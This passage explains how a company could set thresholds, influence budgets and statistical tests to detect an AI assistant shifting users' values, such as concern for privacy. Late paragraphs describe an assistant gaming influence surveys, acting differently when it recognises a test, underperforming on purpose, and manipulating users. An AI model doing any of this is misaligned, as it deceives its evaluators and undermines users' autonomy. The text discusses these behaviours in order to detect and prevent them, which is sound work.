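A company could also compare its assistant with a human persuader. Professional canvassers moved people by 6.9 points in a single conversation, so the company might flag any larger shift. This threshold is easy to explain to the public, but it allows an assistant as much influence as someone paid to persuade, even though people use the assistant for other purposes. A human adviser who isn't trying to persuade anyone would be a fairer comparison.

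The last standard is whether people make different choices. In the privacy study, 46% of the assistant group and 40% of the other group let a company store their chats permanently, so the assistant changed the choices of at least 6 people in 100. A threshold of 5 in 100 has a clear practical meaning. But choices also depend on the available options and prices, so a large shift in preferences may not change any choices until something else changes too.

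The same result passes some of these tests and fails others.

| Standard | Possible threshold | Privacy study | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change users notice | 8 points | 5 points | No |
| Ten years of ordinary change | 1.75 points | 5 points | Yes |
| A professional canvasser's effect | 6.9 points | 5 points | No |
| Changed choices | 5 people in 100 | 6 people in 100 | Yes |

A company could get the answer it wanted by picking the standard after seeing the results. The best starting point is to ask users in advance which changes they would mind, so that the company doesn't have to decide for them which changes matter. A good second test is whether users' choices change, because this shows whether the shift has consequences.

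### Influence budgets

These thresholds apply to one moment, but Kanwal and Tran propose limits that apply over time. At each step, such as a week, they measure the distance between average preferences under the new system and under the baseline. This distance must stay within δmax at every step, and the sum of the distances over all steps must stay within a budget, B.

The table shows how three assistants could use up a budget over four weeks. The figures are distances from the baseline, in points.

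| Week | Gradual shift | Sudden, lasting shift | Sudden, fading shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 12.5 | 20 | 11 |

With a budget of 15, only the second assistant fails. A survey at the end of week 4 would give the first two assistants the same score, even though the second had influenced people for longer. But any lasting shift will eventually exceed any budget. Even a half-point shift would use up this one in 30 weeks, so the budget makes sense only for a fixed period.

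Kanwal and Tran describe δmax as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline. If δmax is 6, an assistant that shifts people by 5 points overnight passes, just like one that takes a year. To limit speed, the company would also have to cap how much the distance changes from one week to the next.

Random error also counts toward the budget, because distances can't be negative and so the errors add up instead of canceling out. With 500 people in each group, random error alone would produce an average weekly distance of about 1 point. After a year of weekly surveys, an assistant with no effect would have a total of about 50. The company has to either add this amount to the budget or estimate it and subtract it from the total.

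Kanwal and Tran don't specify values for B and δmax or the type of distance, but they argue that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. By that reasoning, an assistant that remembers its users and talks with them every day should have a tighter budget than a tool people use once a year.

### Showing that a shift is small

Finding no statistically significant shift isn't enough for a company to claim that its assistant passed, because a small study can miss a large shift. Suppose a study with 50 people per group estimates a shift of −1 point, after adjusting for first answers, with a 90% confidence interval from about −6.9 to 4.9. The shift isn't significant, but the data are compatible with a fall larger than the one in the privacy study.

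Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test presumes that the shift is large unless the data show otherwise. The company first chooses a margin, such as 3 points in either direction. It then tests the claim that the true shift is a fall of 3 points or more, and the claim that it is a rise of 3 points or more. The company can say that the shift is smaller than 3 points only if the data reject both claims. With a 5% risk of error in each test, this is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and 3.

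The assistant fails this test in the small study. With 500 people per group and the same estimate of −1, the interval runs from −2.9 to 0.9, so the assistant passes.

In the privacy study, the estimated shift was −5 and the 90% interval runs from −6.9 to −3.1. The conclusion depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Position of the interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Entirely beyond the threshold | Flag the assistant |
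| 5 points | On both sides of the threshold | Undecided |
| 7 points | Entirely within the threshold | The shift is small enough |

The company has to choose in advance how to treat an undecided result. Counting it as a pass would reward the company for running small, noisy studies. Requiring more data before release is safer because it gives the company a reason to run good studies, though it makes testing more expensive. If an assistant has no effect, an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 3 points requires about 610 people per group. With a margin of 1 point, it requires about 5,500.

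### Flagging people and flagging systems

Flagging individual users can miss most value drift, even though the drift happens to individuals. With the reliable change index's cutoff of 38 points, and leaving aside the fall that both groups shared, the company would flag 2.5% of people if the assistant had no effect and only 4.4% if it lowered everyone's concern by 5 points. In the second case, it would miss over 95% of the people who had changed.

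A service with a million users and no effect on any of them would produce 25,000 false flags.

Individual flags work better when a few people change a lot, for example if a tenth of users fall by 25 points and the rest don't change.

| Flag a fall of at least | Affected users flagged | Unaffected users flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 50% | 9.9% | 64% |
| 38 points | 25% | 2.5% | 47% |
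| 50 points | 10% | 0.5% | 31% |

No cutoff separates affected users from unaffected ones well. A lower cutoff catches more of the affected users, but false flags far outnumber them. The company could still use a flag as a reason to ask a user further questions, but it shouldn't tell her that the assistant has changed her values.

Comparing groups is far more reliable than flagging individuals. With 500 people in each group and an adjustment for their first answers, a test with the same 2.5% risk of wrongly reporting a fall would detect a 5-point fall about 99% of the time. The company would learn that the assistant lowers concern for privacy, but not whose concern it lowered. That is usually enough to decide whether to release or change the assistant.

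False alarms add up in group tests as well. If the company runs 20 independent tests, on different values or different versions of the assistant, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag. It could repeat the study after each flag. Two studies in a row would both give a false alarm only about 0.06% of the time, and would still both detect a real 5-point fall about 99% of the time. Repeating the study would take another month, during which users may continue to change if the assistant is already on the market.

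### Which measure to use

The three families of measures have different strengths as triggers for a review.

| | Attitude scales | Willingness to pay and other trade-offs | Distances between rankings or utility functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Good for small average shifts, but affected by changes in how people use the scale | Good near the prices or amounts on offer, poor elsewhere | Good for changes across many options, but rankings miss shifts that reverse no pair |
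| Cost | Low: a few minutes per person | Moderate, or high if the purchases are real | Low for one ranking, high for utilities, which take many choices |
| Unit | Scale points or standard deviations | Money, time or another sacrifice | Usually 0 to 1, with no direction |
| Noise | Moderate | Often high for one person | High, and errors make distances larger |
| Ease of gaming | High: wording and choice of items | Moderate: price range and description | High: choice of options and formula |

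Attitude scales are best for raising the first flag, because a company can practically ask many people about many values. Trade-offs are better for confirming a flag, since they show whether people will give up less for something they say they care less about. Distances are most useful for describing what has changed, once the company knows that something has. They are the weakest basis for a fixed threshold because they don't show the direction of a change and they depend on which options are listed.

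The company also has to decide how to combine the measures. Suppose each of three measures has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. If any one of them can trigger a review, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 7% and the chance of detection to 99%. If at least two have to agree, the figures are about 0.2% and 90%. This assumes the measures' errors are independent, which is optimistic when the same people answer all the questions. Requiring two is sensible if a review is expensive, or just one if a missed shift would be hard to undo.

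Any measure becomes easier to game once a company trains its assistant to pass it. An assistant that learns to keep four survey answers steady might remind users how much they value privacy just before each survey, while still encouraging them to share everything. An outside evaluator could prevent this by keeping some questions secret and changing them between studies, as long as both groups answer the same ones.

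The assistant may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of weapons risks. The same concern applies to studies of influence, so a company should check that its assistant behaves the same way in the study as with ordinary customers.

### Size and wrongness

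We can't tell from the size of a shift whether anything is wrong with it. A good course on data protection might raise students' concern for privacy by 10 points, twice as much as the assistant lowered it, so any threshold on size that flags the assistant would flag the course too. Schools, doctors and friends all change what people want, often for the better. Kanwal and Tran accept this, and describe influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable.

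A flag should start a review rather than decide its outcome. The size of a shift is a reasonable way to choose what to review, because a company can't investigate every small change and large shifts do more damage if they turn out to be wrong. Reviewers then have to consider things that a distance or a rating can't measure.

One consideration is whether people consented to the shift. Students enrol on a course to learn about data protection, but few people use an assistant in order to care less about privacy. The company could separately examine users who ask for help to stop worrying about their data, since they have sought such a change.

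How the preferences changed also matters. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, from rational persuasion, which gives her reasons and evidence she can examine. Reviewers could read a sample of chats to see whether the assistant gave true and relevant reasons. They may find that it never discussed privacy, and that users' preferences changed because permanent storage was the default setting. Kanwal and Tran treat the system's actions and the design of the interaction as separate sources of influence, so a review should cover the settings and menus as well as the messages.

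Reviewers can also ask whether people later endorse the change. Kanwal and Tran judge the change by the person's preferences at the end of the period, but an assistant could pass this test by changing people so thoroughly that they approve of the result. It would help to ask users at the start how they would feel about such a change, and to ask them again after some weeks without the assistant. If they approve both times, there is little reason to object. If they object at the start but approve at the end, measurement can't settle which judgement counts, so somebody has to decide.

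Using the size of a shift only to trigger a review also avoids a problem with strict limits. Kanwal and Tran's scheme rules out any system that exceeds its influence budget, whatever the reason. But they acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have developed without intervention is the wrong standard when their existing path is harmful, as with addiction. An assistant that helped gamblers lose interest in betting would exceed a tight budget, but a review could approve it.

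An assistant that stays below the threshold may still have done something wrong. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people even when it fails, because it doesn't respect their ability to decide for themselves. A company should therefore also start a review when the assistant frightens, shames or misleads users, even if their preferences haven't moved.
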